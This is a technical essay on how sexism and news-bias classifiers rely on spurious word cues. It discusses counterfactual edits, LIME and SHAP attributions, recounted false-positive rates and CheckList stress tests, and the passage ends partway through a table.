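People disagree much more about whether a message is sexist than about whether a reviewer liked a film, so a sexism detector can go wrong in two ways. It may rely on the wrong words, as the review classifiers did with "horror", or its training labels may record something other than sexism. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021) tested for both problems. They took their definition of sexism from questionnaires psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes, and paid workers to edit the sexism out of messages.

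### A definition taken from questionnaires

Earlier detectors were based on different definitions of sexism. Some researchers had collected abuse of women and others patronising compliments, so a classifier trained on one kind may fail to detect the other. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture.

In psychological questionnaires on sexism, people rate how far they agree with each of a series of statements. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, whose items *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reprints, measures hostile sexism with statements such as "Women are too easily offended." It also measures benevolent sexism, which flatters women while treating them as weak or in need of protection. One such item is the statement that many women have a purity that few men have. Some items are reverse-coded,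 so agreement indicates less sexism. An example is the statement that feminists are not trying to give women more power than men.

Samory and colleagues gathered 941 items from 29 questionnaires published between 1936 and 2015. They removed 72 duplicates and another 105 items, most of which were tied to one country, religion or gender. Of the remaining 764 items, 536 are sexist statements and 228 are reverse-coded. Five crowdworkers labelled each item, and the majority agreed with the questionnaires on 743 of the 764. Most of the 21 exceptions express benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

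The researchers used the questionnaire items in two ways. First, they built a codebook by sorting the items into four kinds of sexist content: rules for how women or men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, approval of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. Questionnaires measure opinions, but people online also insult each other without stating an opinion, so the codebook has a separate category for attacks on someone because of their sex. The codebook counts a message as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist, and it excludes abuse unrelated to the target's sex.

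The questionnaire items also served as a test set. Sexist and reverse-coded items cover the same subjects in the same neutral tone, so a detector cannot use rude language or mentions of women to tell them apart.

### Most of the "sexist" tweets were not

Samory and colleagues had crowdworkers use the codebook to relabel a sample of 678 tweets from each of three existing collections. The workers first had to pass a test on the definition, and a tweet counted as sexist only if at least three of five annotators said so. In a collection of benevolent sexism, 183 of the 678 tweets counted as sexist. In a collection of hostile sexism, 278 did. In the third collection, which its makers had labelled as neither sexist nor racist, only 8 did.

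Many of the rejected tweets in the hostile collection were rude without being sexist. Some wished violence on a woman named Kat, whom Samory and colleagues identify as a television host, but did not mention her sex. The earlier annotators worked from other definitions, so they were not necessarily careless. Annotators who see a single tweet also miss its context, and a person who hounds a woman on television may do so because she is a woman. But a classifier trained on the old labels would learn from such tweets to treat ordinary abuse as sexism.

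The researchers also collected a new set of tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". In a pilot, this phrase made annotators more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist, so it acted as a surface cue for people too. They deleted the phrase before the main labelling, and annotators still labelled 773 of 1,280 tweets sexist.

### Editing the sexism out

The workers then had to change each sexist message as little as possible so that it was no longer sexist but still made sense. For example, they could turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into a statement that women are usually as smart as men, or that they are usually not as tall. They produced 2,247 edited versions from 1,303 sexist messages. Other annotators checked the edits, and the researchers threw out the 2.3% that still seemed sexist. The workers did not edit any non-sexist messages to make them sexist.

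Samory and colleagues made two versions of each test set. Both were half sexist and half non-sexist, but in the second, edited messages replaced all the ordinary non-sexist ones.

The first baseline was a deliberately crude detector that flags any text containing a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress". On the three older collections with their original labels, it reached a macro F1 of 73%. It works without any measure of sexism because the sexist tweets in those collections are about men and women, and most of the others are about something else. A second baseline, Perspective's toxicity score, did worst on all the collections of tweets. It gave higher scores to non-sexist tweets from the hostile collection than to sexist tweets from the benevolent one, evidently because it responded to aggressive phrasing.

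A logistic regression trained on the relabeled older collections had a macro F1 of about 90% on ordinary test messages and below 70% on the edited version. Both tests used the same kind of sexist messages, so the drop must come almost entirely from false positives. If the classifier initially misclassified 10% of each class, it would have to flag nearly half of the edited messages as sexist for its macro F1 to fall to 70%.

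Training on edited messages largely fixed this. When edited messages replaced half of the non-sexist training examples, the classifiers did at least as well on edited test messages as on ordinary ones. They also did slightly better on ordinary messages than classifiers trained without edits, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The questionnaire items remained difficult. BERT trained on a mixture of all the collections scored 63% on them with edits added to the training data and 60% without. Samory and colleagues call the version with edits their best out-of-domain model, but they also say the mixture included questionnaire items. Even classifiers trained only on questionnaire items reached no more than 72% on the items held back for testing, so unfamiliar academic phrasing explains only part of the difficulty. A logistic regression trained on the original labels of the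 three older collections scored 42%, below what guessing would achieve on balanced data.

### What happened to "Kat"

The weights of the logistic regression show which words it relied on. The table lists the five strongest predictors of each class for classifiers trained on the older collections with the new labels.

| | Signs of sexism | Signs of no sexism |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without edits | sexist (3.83), girl (2.94), rt (2.89), man (2.05), not (1.80) | love (−1.28), people (−1.11), kat (−1.07), happy (−0.78), without (−0.78) |
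| Trained with edits | sexist (4.57), girl (3.28), women (3.19), man (2.80), girls (1.63) | people (−1.77), kid (−1.26), person (−1.12), love (−1.02), racist (−0.89) |

"Kat" counts as evidence that a message is *not* sexist, because the new annotators judged many attacks on her to be abusive but not sexist. Under the old labels, every tweet in the hostile collection was sexist, so her name would presumably have counted as evidence of sexism. Relabelling can reverse a spurious correlation without removing it. "Rt", which marks a retweet, is no better as evidence.

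Both words drop out of the top five after training with edits, and Samory and colleagues welcome the more general words that replace them. But "people", "kid" and "person" are also words a worker might substitute for "women" or "girl" to make a message harmless, so the classifier may have learned the workers' habits. The weights of "girl" and "man" also increased. The two classifiers saw different data, so their weights are not strictly comparable, but a detector that relies more on gendered words should make more mistakes on harmless messages about gender.

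### When edits strengthen a cue

Most of the same researchers examined the edits more closely in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021), which divides them into two types. A construct-driven edit changes what the researchers take to express the construct, which for sexism means gendered words. For example, an editor changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to say that AI should not. A construct-agnostic edit uses a method that would work for many constructs, such as adding "not" or making a claim more tentative. The researchers classified the edits with a program that compared each one with lists of words. Of the sexism edits, 79% added or removed a gendered word and 10% changed a negation. The program classified 89 of the 100 edits that the researchers checked correctly. Those 100 came from datasets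 on sexism, hate speech and film reviews.

The edits increase the weight of gendered words, whereas in the film reviews they reduced the weight of "horror". The review editors left "horror" in place, so it became equally common in both classes, but the tweet editors take the gendered word out. Suppose that "women" appears in 90 of 100 sexist tweets and 40 of 100 non-sexist ones, a ratio of 2.25. Edited tweets then replace half of the non-sexist ones, and only 10 of the 50 edited tweets contain the word. It now appears in 30 non-sexist tweets, 20 original and 10 edited, so the ratio rises to 3. If the editors had changed the claim instead and kept the word in 45 of the 50, the ratio would have fallen to 90/65, or about 1.4.

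Sen and colleagues treated gendered words as "core features" of sexism, so they considered it progress when training on edits moved these words up the ranking. BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on tweets from another collection, which seemed to support their view, but fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the original source. Construct-driven edits helped most for sexism. However, a gendered word can affect the label without determining it, as "not" can in sentence pairs.

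A year later, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this risk in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They kept only the test tweets that contain gendered words, and did the same for hate speech with words for groups such as Muslims. They also used HateCheck, taking only the cases about women for the sexism detectors. The table compares BERT trained without and with edited texts. The miss rate is the share of sexist or hateful texts that the detector fails to flag.

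| Test (without edits → with edits) | False positive rate | Miss rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism: unfamiliar tweets with gendered words | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism: tweets with gendered words from the training source | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Sexism: HateCheck cases about women | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech: unfamiliar tweets with group words | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
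| Hate speech: HateCheck | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.67 → 0.88 |

On the unfamiliar tweets, training on edits made the detector wrongly flag about 220 more of the 1,046 non-sexist tweets and miss about 365 fewer of the 1,178 sexist ones. A developer who looked only at macro F1 would see an improvement, but if a website deletes whatever the detector flags, the people affected include women who report sexism or argue against it.

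BERT's increase in false alarms and drop in misses resemble the effect of a lower threshold, but a lower threshold cannot fully explain them because BERT also got better at telling the two classes apart. The gap between the share of sexist tweets it flagged and the share of non-sexist tweets it flagged grew from 20 points before the edits to 30 points after. These figures also don't prove that the gendered words triggered the false alarms, since Sen and colleagues did not remove the words from the tweets and run the detector again.

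Training on one type of edit at a time gives some evidence about the cause. On HateCheck, construct-driven edits led to the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech, but on the unfamiliar tweets, no type of edit was clearly worst for sexism. On tweets with gendered words from the training source, BERT's false positive rate was 0.21 without edits, 0.25 with an even mixture of the two types, 0.27 with construct-agnostic edits and 0.29 with construct-driven ones. The gendered-word edits probably account for some of the increase, but other edits raised the rate almost as much.

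Training on edits reduced false alarms in only one test, hate speech on HateCheck. Among the cases that BERT newly got right, Sen and colleagues found many kind statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Of the hate speech edits, 55% changed emotional words like "adore", so the training data paired the same group names with both kind and hateful words. The hate speech edits also included both hateful messages made harmless and harmless messages made hateful, while the sexism edits only made sexist messages harmless. That may have helped too, but the false positive rate still rose on real tweets.

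### Edits by people and by language models

Human edits are expensive, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tried to replace them with automatic ones. They had three programs edit the same messages: Polyjuice (built on the early language model GPT-2), Flan-T5 (a small open model) and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on equal amounts of data with each kind of edit and tested them on several collections not used in training.

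Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as human ones, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 helped much less.

The main reason was that many edits did not change the correct label. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each program for each task without looking at the originals, and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed. Flan-T5, for instance, changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that they are less willing, which is just as much a stereotype. Such edits still counted as non-sexist in the training data. ChatGPT failed less often, on 14% of sexism edits and 42% of hate speech edits.

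ChatGPT also changed more of each message, averaging 11.6 words per sexism edit, compared with 2.4 for human editors and 1.7 for Polyjuice. Like the human editors, it often made a message harmless by deleting the gendered word, so better language models alone do not solve the problem of false alarms. An instruction to keep the gendered word and change the claim might solve it, but Sen and colleagues did not try one.

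Current models are much stronger than those of 2023, and researchers now check rewrites as part of producing them. Matton and colleagues had Claude Sonnet judge every rewrite, showing it only the two texts and the intended change. Claude Opus corrected each failed rewrite once, and they discarded any that failed again. They did not test this on sexism, where the judge would also need a definition of sexism.

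### Newer detectors and the same disputed cases

Researchers still disagree about what counts as sexism. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondGender*, argue that recent collections label too much as sexist, including debates about inequality and insults over somebody's conduct. They labelled about 21,000 comments in English and Chinese under a narrower definition, and added labels for hostile phrasing and for prejudice against women and against men. Five of six models wrongly classified Chinese comments that were sexist but not misogynist as misogynist more often when the phrasing was hostile. ChatGPT misclassified 75% of the hostile comments and 64% of the milder ones. The English results showed no consistent pattern. Every model also flagged a historical account that contained sexist words but expressed no prejudice, though that is a single example.

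Classifiers have similar trouble with messages that oppose sexism. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) tested five small open language models on tweets about women in the British Parliament and found that the models often classed anti-sexist tweets as harmful, especially during heated political events. Under the study's unusual labelling rule, a tweet judged by three annotators received the label with the fewest votes, so a tweet that two people considered neutral and one considered sexist was labelled sexist. The rule was meant to preserve minority views, but it makes some of the models' apparent errors hard to interpret.

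A stronger model makes different mistakes from a small trained detector. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the dialect label each one. On the combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for AraBERT, a BERT-type model trained on the comments. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set, but 42–58% of the errors made by AraBERT and a similar trained model.

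Bazaid and Zubiaga read the 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both trained models got right. Thirty-five gave religious advice or rules about modesty, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. The trained models instead missed statements about women's proper role, which often contain no insulting word, and sexist generalisations inside longer comments. GPT-5.6 Terra produced fewer false positives when the prompt included the annotators' definition rather than a gender-neutral one, but many remained.

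The model may have made these errors because it reacted to the subject of gender, as the gendered-word rule does, or because it applied a stricter definition of sexism than the annotators did. A rule about how women should dress arguably fits the first category in Samory and colleagues' codebook, expectations about behaviour, yet all three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 religious comments not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they cannot tell from their data whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently. Editing the comments so that the same religious rules applied to men would help distinguish these explanations.

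People often disagree about what is sexist, even when they share a language and a definition. The three annotators split on 34% of the Arabic comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models were wrong on 30–45% of these disputed comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators labelled parliamentary speeches, and their kappa for whether a speech was sexist at all was only 0.34 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude's agreement with the labels they settled on after discussion was higher, at 0.49. A detector's score on speeches like these depends heavily on who labelled them.

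## Which words drive the decisions of news bias detectors

A detector of biased news is often right to flag a sentence because of one word, whereas a sexism detector should not flag a message merely because it contains "women". If a reporter writes that a senator "boasted" about a vote, the verb may be the only slanted word in the sentence. Researchers studying which words a news bias detector relies on therefore also have to decide which words it should rely on.

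### Loaded words and selected facts

A news article can also be biased in its choice of facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this informational bias and distinguishes it from lexical bias, which comes from word choice. Its example of lexical bias is a Fox News report that Paul Ryan faced "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". An editor could tone this down and still report that Biden interrupted. Informational bias comes from tangential, speculative or background details that sway readers' opinion of someone. When Democratic candidates demanded the release of a report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox News added that several had used petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. The same detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

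Fan and colleagues had annotators mark lexical bias (loaded wording) and informational bias in 300 articles, in which three American outlets covered the same 100 events. They found 1,249 passages with informational bias and 478 with lexical bias, so a perfect detector of loaded wording would still miss almost three quarters of the slanted passages. Two annotators working separately also agreed little on lexical bias. The overlap between their marked passages had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.34 for informational bias. Some of the disagreement arose because annotators occasionally marked a neutral mention of a policy they disliked as bias against the politician who supported it.

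### How experts labelled BABE

Most work on single sentences deals with lexical bias and uses BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), which *HierBias* (2026) describes as still the primary benchmark. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) took BABE's 3,700 sentences from articles on 12 controversial topics, published by 14 American news outlets between January 2017 and June 2020. They picked the sentences by hand and deliberately looked for biased ones. This can create the kind of selection that Veitch and colleagues describe, for instance if the researchers noticed sentences about a famous politician mainly when those sentences were biased.

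The experts were master's students with at least six months' experience in the subject. They followed detailed guidelines, met weekly for their first three weeks to defend their labels, and worked at about 40 sentences an hour. For each sentence, they marked any words that made it biased and then labelled the whole sentence. Five of them labelled all 3,700 sentences, and each sentence received the majority label.

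Crowdworkers had already labelled 1,700 of these sentences for an earlier collection. They called 60% of them biased, while a panel of eight experts called 44% biased. Agreement among the crowdworkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.21. The experts' alpha was 0.39 on the same sentences and 0.40 on the full set. Since about half of the sentences are biased, an alpha of 0.40 means that two experts gave a sentence different labels roughly 30% of the time. Many of the majority labels used to train a detector therefore come from close votes.

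Spinde and colleagues trained several detectors on BABE. One that used hand-built word lists and grammatical features had a macro F1 of 0.569, and RoBERTa reached 0.799.

Krieger, Spinde and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News*, built DA-RoBERTa by training RoBERTa first on 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences and then on BABE, where it scored 0.814. Each pair contains a sentence that broke Wikipedia's neutrality rule and a neutral rewrite. The pairs work much like counterfactually augmented data, because the subject usually stays the same while the label changes.

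Ghosh and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on BABE, without the Wikipedia step. They named the resulting model Bias-Detector and reported a macro F1 of 0.926. Parry-Jones used this detector on Welsh political news.

### Scoring words by deleting them

RoBERTa has no list of word weights to inspect, so researchers use feature attribution, which gives each word a score for its influence on one decision. A popular method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs only the classifier's outputs:

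1. Make many copies of the sentence and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier f on every copy z and record the probability of "biased", f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original sentence and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple model g, in which each word that is present adds a fixed amount to the probability, by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². A limit on the number of words keeps the result readable.

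The fixed amounts are the words' scores. Take an invented detector and a sentence about the politician Harlow in which only two words affect the output:

| Words left in the sentence | Probability of "biased" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| "Harlow" only | 0.40 |
| "bragged" only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Suppose copies missing one of the words get half the weight of the full sentence, and the copy missing both gets a quarter. The best fit then gives "Harlow" a score of 0.23 and "bragged" 0.43. The fit is imperfect because the name adds 0.10 on its own but 0.30 next to "bragged", and a model with one fixed amount per word cannot match both.

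LIME is most useful when it shows that a classifier relies on an obviously irrelevant word. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words driving one decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words are enough to show, without editing any messages, that the classifier learned from message headers rather than religious content.

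### Rare words with strong connotations

Wessel and Horych ran LIME on a RoBERTa detector trained on BABE, using only the sentences labelled biased. They made 100 altered copies of each sentence and kept its five highest-scoring words. They then averaged each word's scores across sentences, which gave 4,237 words with scores from −0.377 to 0.776, most of them close to zero. The highest-scoring words, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", occur only once in the dataset. Wessel and Horych see this as a sign that the detector relies too much on rare, emotionally charged words and may capture little of the context, though they call the scores "merely suggestive".

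Averaging explains part of the pattern. A common word's score is an average over many sentences, which pulls it towards the middle, while a word that occurs once keeps its single score. With roughly 1,800 biased sentences and five words from each, a word on the list has about two scores on average, so the most extreme scores would probably belong to rare words whatever the detector did. The scores are also noisy, because BABE's sentences average about 33 words and the scores for each sentence are estimated from only 100 copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the random sampling of copies makes LIME's results uncertain. This uncertainty matters most for a word with a single score.

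A detector of lexical bias should react to loaded words like "heartlessness", so the scores do not reveal a fault even if they are exact. Eight of the experts labelled 1,700 sentences and marked an average of about two words per biased sentence. A detector that relied mostly on one or two words would be judging sentences in roughly the same way as the experts.

A word that occurs once is also a poor candidate for a spurious correlation. In the test that Gardner and colleagues proposed, a word seen in one biased sentence has a z of 1, well below any sensible threshold. The detector is therefore unlikely to have learned from BABE that "heartlessness" goes with bias, and more likely picked up the word's tone from RoBERTa's pretraining on general text. That would be a strength, since the detector could then recognise loaded words that are not in BABE. A less flattering explanation is that it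 memorised the sentence, which is possible because Wessel and Horych ran LIME on the training data.

The choice of sentences limits the analysis more than the choice of method does. Spurious cues do harm by causing false alarms in neutral sentences, and Wessel and Horych scored none of those. Their finding would point to a fault in the detector if it also flagged "heartlessness" where the reporter was only quoting a critic, or where the word was the title of a play.

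### A name without a sentence

A politician's name is more likely to be a spurious cue, since naming someone is not slanted wording. The BABE detector classed the name "Donald Trump" on its own as biased (probability of bias 0.531) and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased (0.191).

Trump's name scores only 0.031 above the usual threshold of 0.5, so retraining the detector with a different random start could easily change the label. About half of BABE's sentences are biased, so a detector with no evidence either way should output a probability near 0.5. By that standard, Trump's name has almost no effect, and Clinton's is the unusual one because it pushes the output well towards "not biased". But confirming which name is unusual would require a baseline, such as the scores of a few hundred other politicians' names, and Wessel and Horych report only these two.

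A name can also have more effect when combined with another word than on its own. In the invented detector above, "Harlow" alone raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.40, but next to "bragged" it adds three times as much.

### Shapley values

Shapley values combine a word's effects in different contexts into one score. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to classifiers under the name SHAP. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

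The invented sentence has two orders:

- With "Harlow" first, the name raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.40, a change of 0.10. "Bragged" then raises it to 0.90, a change of 0.50.
- With "bragged" first, the verb raises it from 0.30 to 0.60, a change of 0.30. "Harlow" then adds another 0.30.

The average is 0.20 for "Harlow" and 0.40 for "bragged". Together they make 0.60, exactly the distance from the baseline of 0.30 to the final 0.90. For a set F of words, the general formula is

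φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one score per word, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the actual output. A missing word gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the word's score does not fall. LIME's scores for the invented sentence lack the first property, because its fitted model predicts 0.88 for the full sentence instead of the actual 0.90.

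A 33-word sentence has more than eight billion subsets of words, so SHAP relies on approximations. It also has to run the detector on sentences with words hidden, which are unlike the sentences in newspapers.

### Larger scores for false alarms

Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, used SHAP to compare Bias-Detector with DA-RoBERTa on BABE's test sentences. For each detector, he analysed up to 100 sentences it correctly flagged as biased, 100 neutral sentences it correctly passed, and all of its false alarms, since there were fewer than 100.

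The influential words overall were much like those in Wessel and Horych's list. Bias-Detector's included "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious", and DA-RoBERTa's included "flippantly", "lashed" and, again, "heartlessness". Bias-Detector's words had larger scores on average in false alarms (0.035) than in correct flags, and Ghosh concludes that it assigns stronger evidence to its false alarms. DA-RoBERTa's words had smaller scores in false alarms (0.022) than in correct flags. Bias-Detector was also more confident in its false alarms, with an average probability of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for DA-RoBERTa.

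The measure does not establish that conclusion, because Ghosh averaged the size of the scores and ignored their sign. Suppose that the four words of a false alarm score +0.30, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, while each of the four words in a correct flag scores +0.10. The false alarm has the larger average size, 0.125 against 0.10, but its scores add up to only 0.30, against 0.40 for the correct flag. Something similar seems to have happened with Bias-Detector, where three of the most influential words in the false alarms, "said", "Tuesday" and "could", pushed the output towards "not biased". Sentence length also affects the average, because a short sentence divides the same total among fewer words. The scores show that individual words moved the output more in the false alarms, in both directions.

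The word "illegal" pushed Bias-Detector towards "biased" in both correct flags (0.35) and false alarms (0.14). For DA-RoBERTa, "claims" raised the score in false alarms, and related forms such as "claimed" raised it in correct flags. Both words can be slanted or neutral. "Illegal" is a contested label for a migrant but a plain description of a parking space. A reporter who writes that someone "claims" something may be hinting at doubt or just avoiding repeating "says".

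### Recounting the false alarms

Ghosh gives false positive rates of 15.6% for Bias-Detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa. These are shares of the sentences he sampled for SHAP analysis (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). Each sample includes 100 correct flags, which a false positive rate should exclude, and the result depends on his sampling cap. With a cap of 200 instead of 100, the same 37 false alarms would have given Bias-Detector a rate of 8.5%.

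His other figures are enough to work out the real rates. Bias-Detector made 37 false alarms with a precision of 0.9237, so it must have correctly flagged about 448 biased sentences. With a recall of 0.8014, that means there were 559 biased sentences in total. The public release on Hugging Face's *BABE* page has 1,000 test sentences, so the other 441 are neutral. The same calculation for DA-RoBERTa gives the same totals, and both sets of counts reproduce the reported accuracy.

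| | Bias-Detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences flagged | 448 | 394 |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |
| Neutral sentences wrongly flagged | 37 | 12 |
| Neutral sentences passed | 404 | 429 |
| False positive rate | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.852 | 0.823 |

The true rates are about half of those reported, and the relative gap between the detectors is somewhat wider. DA-RoBERTa makes 68% fewer false alarms, rather than 63%.

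DA-RoBERTa raises 25 fewer false alarms than Bias-Detector but misses 54 more biased sentences. Training on 180,000 pairs of slanted and neutral sentences may have made it better at recognizing neutral reporting. Or it may simply be less likely to flag any sentence, biased or not, in which case raising Bias-Detector's threshold would produce much the same result. Comparing their false positive rates at equal recall would help separate these explanations, but Ghosh used a single threshold for each model.

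Ghosh cites McNemar's test, which compares two detectors on the sentences that only one of them got right, to show that the difference in false alarms was not due to chance. But he applied the test to errors of every kind, so his result (p = 0.017) supports the claim that Bias-Detector is more accurate overall, not his claim about false alarms. That p-value implies 137 such sentences, of which Bias-Detector was right on 83 and DA-RoBERTa on 54. The difference in false alarms is still statistically significant, because on the neutral sentences alone the test gives p < 0.001 however much the two sets of false alarms overlap.

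Both rates may be higher on unfamiliar text. Ghosh and colleagues write that they trained Bias-Detector on the full BABE dataset, so it may already have seen the test sentences, and DA-RoBERTa may have seen some of them too. More than half of the test sentences are biased. The share in a newspaper is probably smaller, which would make more of a detector's flags wrong. Among 1,000 sentences of which 100 are biased, a detector with Bias-Detector's rates would flag about 80 biased sentences and 76 neutral ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. One with DA-RoBERTa's rates would flag about 70 biased sentences and 24 neutral ones.

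For the Welsh study, Parry-Jones gave Bias-Detector each mention of a party with the sentences before and after it, and noticed that it flagged a larger share when the passages were longer. More context may reveal more bias, but it is also more likely to include a word like "illegal".

### The earlier evidence from attention

A few months before the SHAP study, Ghosh and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two detectors. They wrote that DA-RoBERTa produces many false positives, whereas Bias-Detector is not oversensitive to politically charged terms. They based this on the models' attention weights. Models like RoBERTa process a sentence in layers, and each layer updates the internal representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words. Attention weights set the proportions of the mixture, so a heat map of them appears to show which words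 were important to the model's decision.

Ghosh and colleagues published heat maps for two sentences. DA-RoBERTa wrongly flagged a neutral sentence about the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez embracing the term "Democratic socialism", with much of its attention on those two words. Bias-Detector correctly classified the sentence as neutral, with more attention on "has embraced". Only Bias-Detector flagged the second sentence, which was biased and praised a politician's achievements. Two sentences are too few to show how often a detector makes a certain mistake. On the 441 neutral test sentences, Bias-Detector made three times as many false alarms as DA-RoBERTa, and the politically charged word "illegal" was a prominent cause.

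Attention heat maps are weak evidence of which words drive a classifier's decisions, however many are examined. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one means by an explanation. The alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so in their view the earlier results had not proved attention useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know how much each input word mattered should use a method designed to measure that. Claims about oversensitivity to political terms are claims about how much those words mattered, so SHAP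 is the better of Ghosh's two sources of evidence.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which are easy to confuse when reading a heat map. An explanation is plausible if it highlights the words a person would have picked, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Plausibility can be measured on BABE because the experts marked the biased words. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on a balanced part of the dataset and compared three attention-based scores with those marks. No score was consistently the best across models. They also trained the models to attend to the marked words, which changed the macro F1 only slightly and did not always improve it. "Has embraced" is a plausible phrase to highlight, but it may not be why Bias-Detector passed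 the sentence.

### Why a word's score needs an edit test

LIME and SHAP are closer to a perturbation test than attention is, since they alter the input and record how the output changes. But the copies they create are fragments, and nobody decides the correct label for a fragment. A score of 0.14 for "illegal" therefore measures how much the word moved the output, not how much it should have. A person has to judge that afterwards, which is easy for "Posting" and much harder for "illegal".

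Each SHAP score also applies only to the sentence it was computed for. If Bias-Detector wrongly flags "Police said on Tuesday that the parking was illegal", and SHAP gives "illegal" the highest score, the detector may react to that word wherever it appears, or only in combination with "police". A Shapley value averages over such combinations, as it did for Harlow, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

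An edit test starts from the correct label. Replacing "illegal" with "against the rules" in a neutral sentence about parking leaves it neutral, so if the detector flags only the original, the word caused the flag in that sentence. Repeating the swap in a few dozen neutral sentences on different subjects would show whether the detector generally makes this mistake. To test "heartlessness", the tester needs pairs of sentences that both contain the word but have different correct labels, such as a reporter's own remark about a minister's heartlessness and a report that an opponent accused the minister of it. Wessel and Horych built tests of both kinds for their detector, including one that places loaded statements inside quotation marks.

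## Stress tests of a news bias detector

Wessel and Horych based their tests on CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList borrows from software engineering, where programmers often test a program by giving it inputs with known answers, without looking at the code. It tests language models the same way, so it also works on commercial systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

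### How CheckList works

The tester goes through a list of capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and fairness, and tries to write up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that all need the same skill. For example, a sentiment classifier should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test might change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, which should not affect the tweet's sentiment.
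- A directional test might add "You are lame" to the tweet, which should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can use unlabelled text.

A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" can produce test sentences in bulk. A program fills each gap from a list and generates every combination, so 10 negations, 20 verbs and 30 things give 6,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret" for "I really ___ the flight", and the tester then sorts them by sentiment.

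Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, along with a RoBERTa model trained on sentences from film reviews. The table gives the share of cases each model failed. In the invariance tests, a model failed a case only if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Failure rate (%) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
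|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
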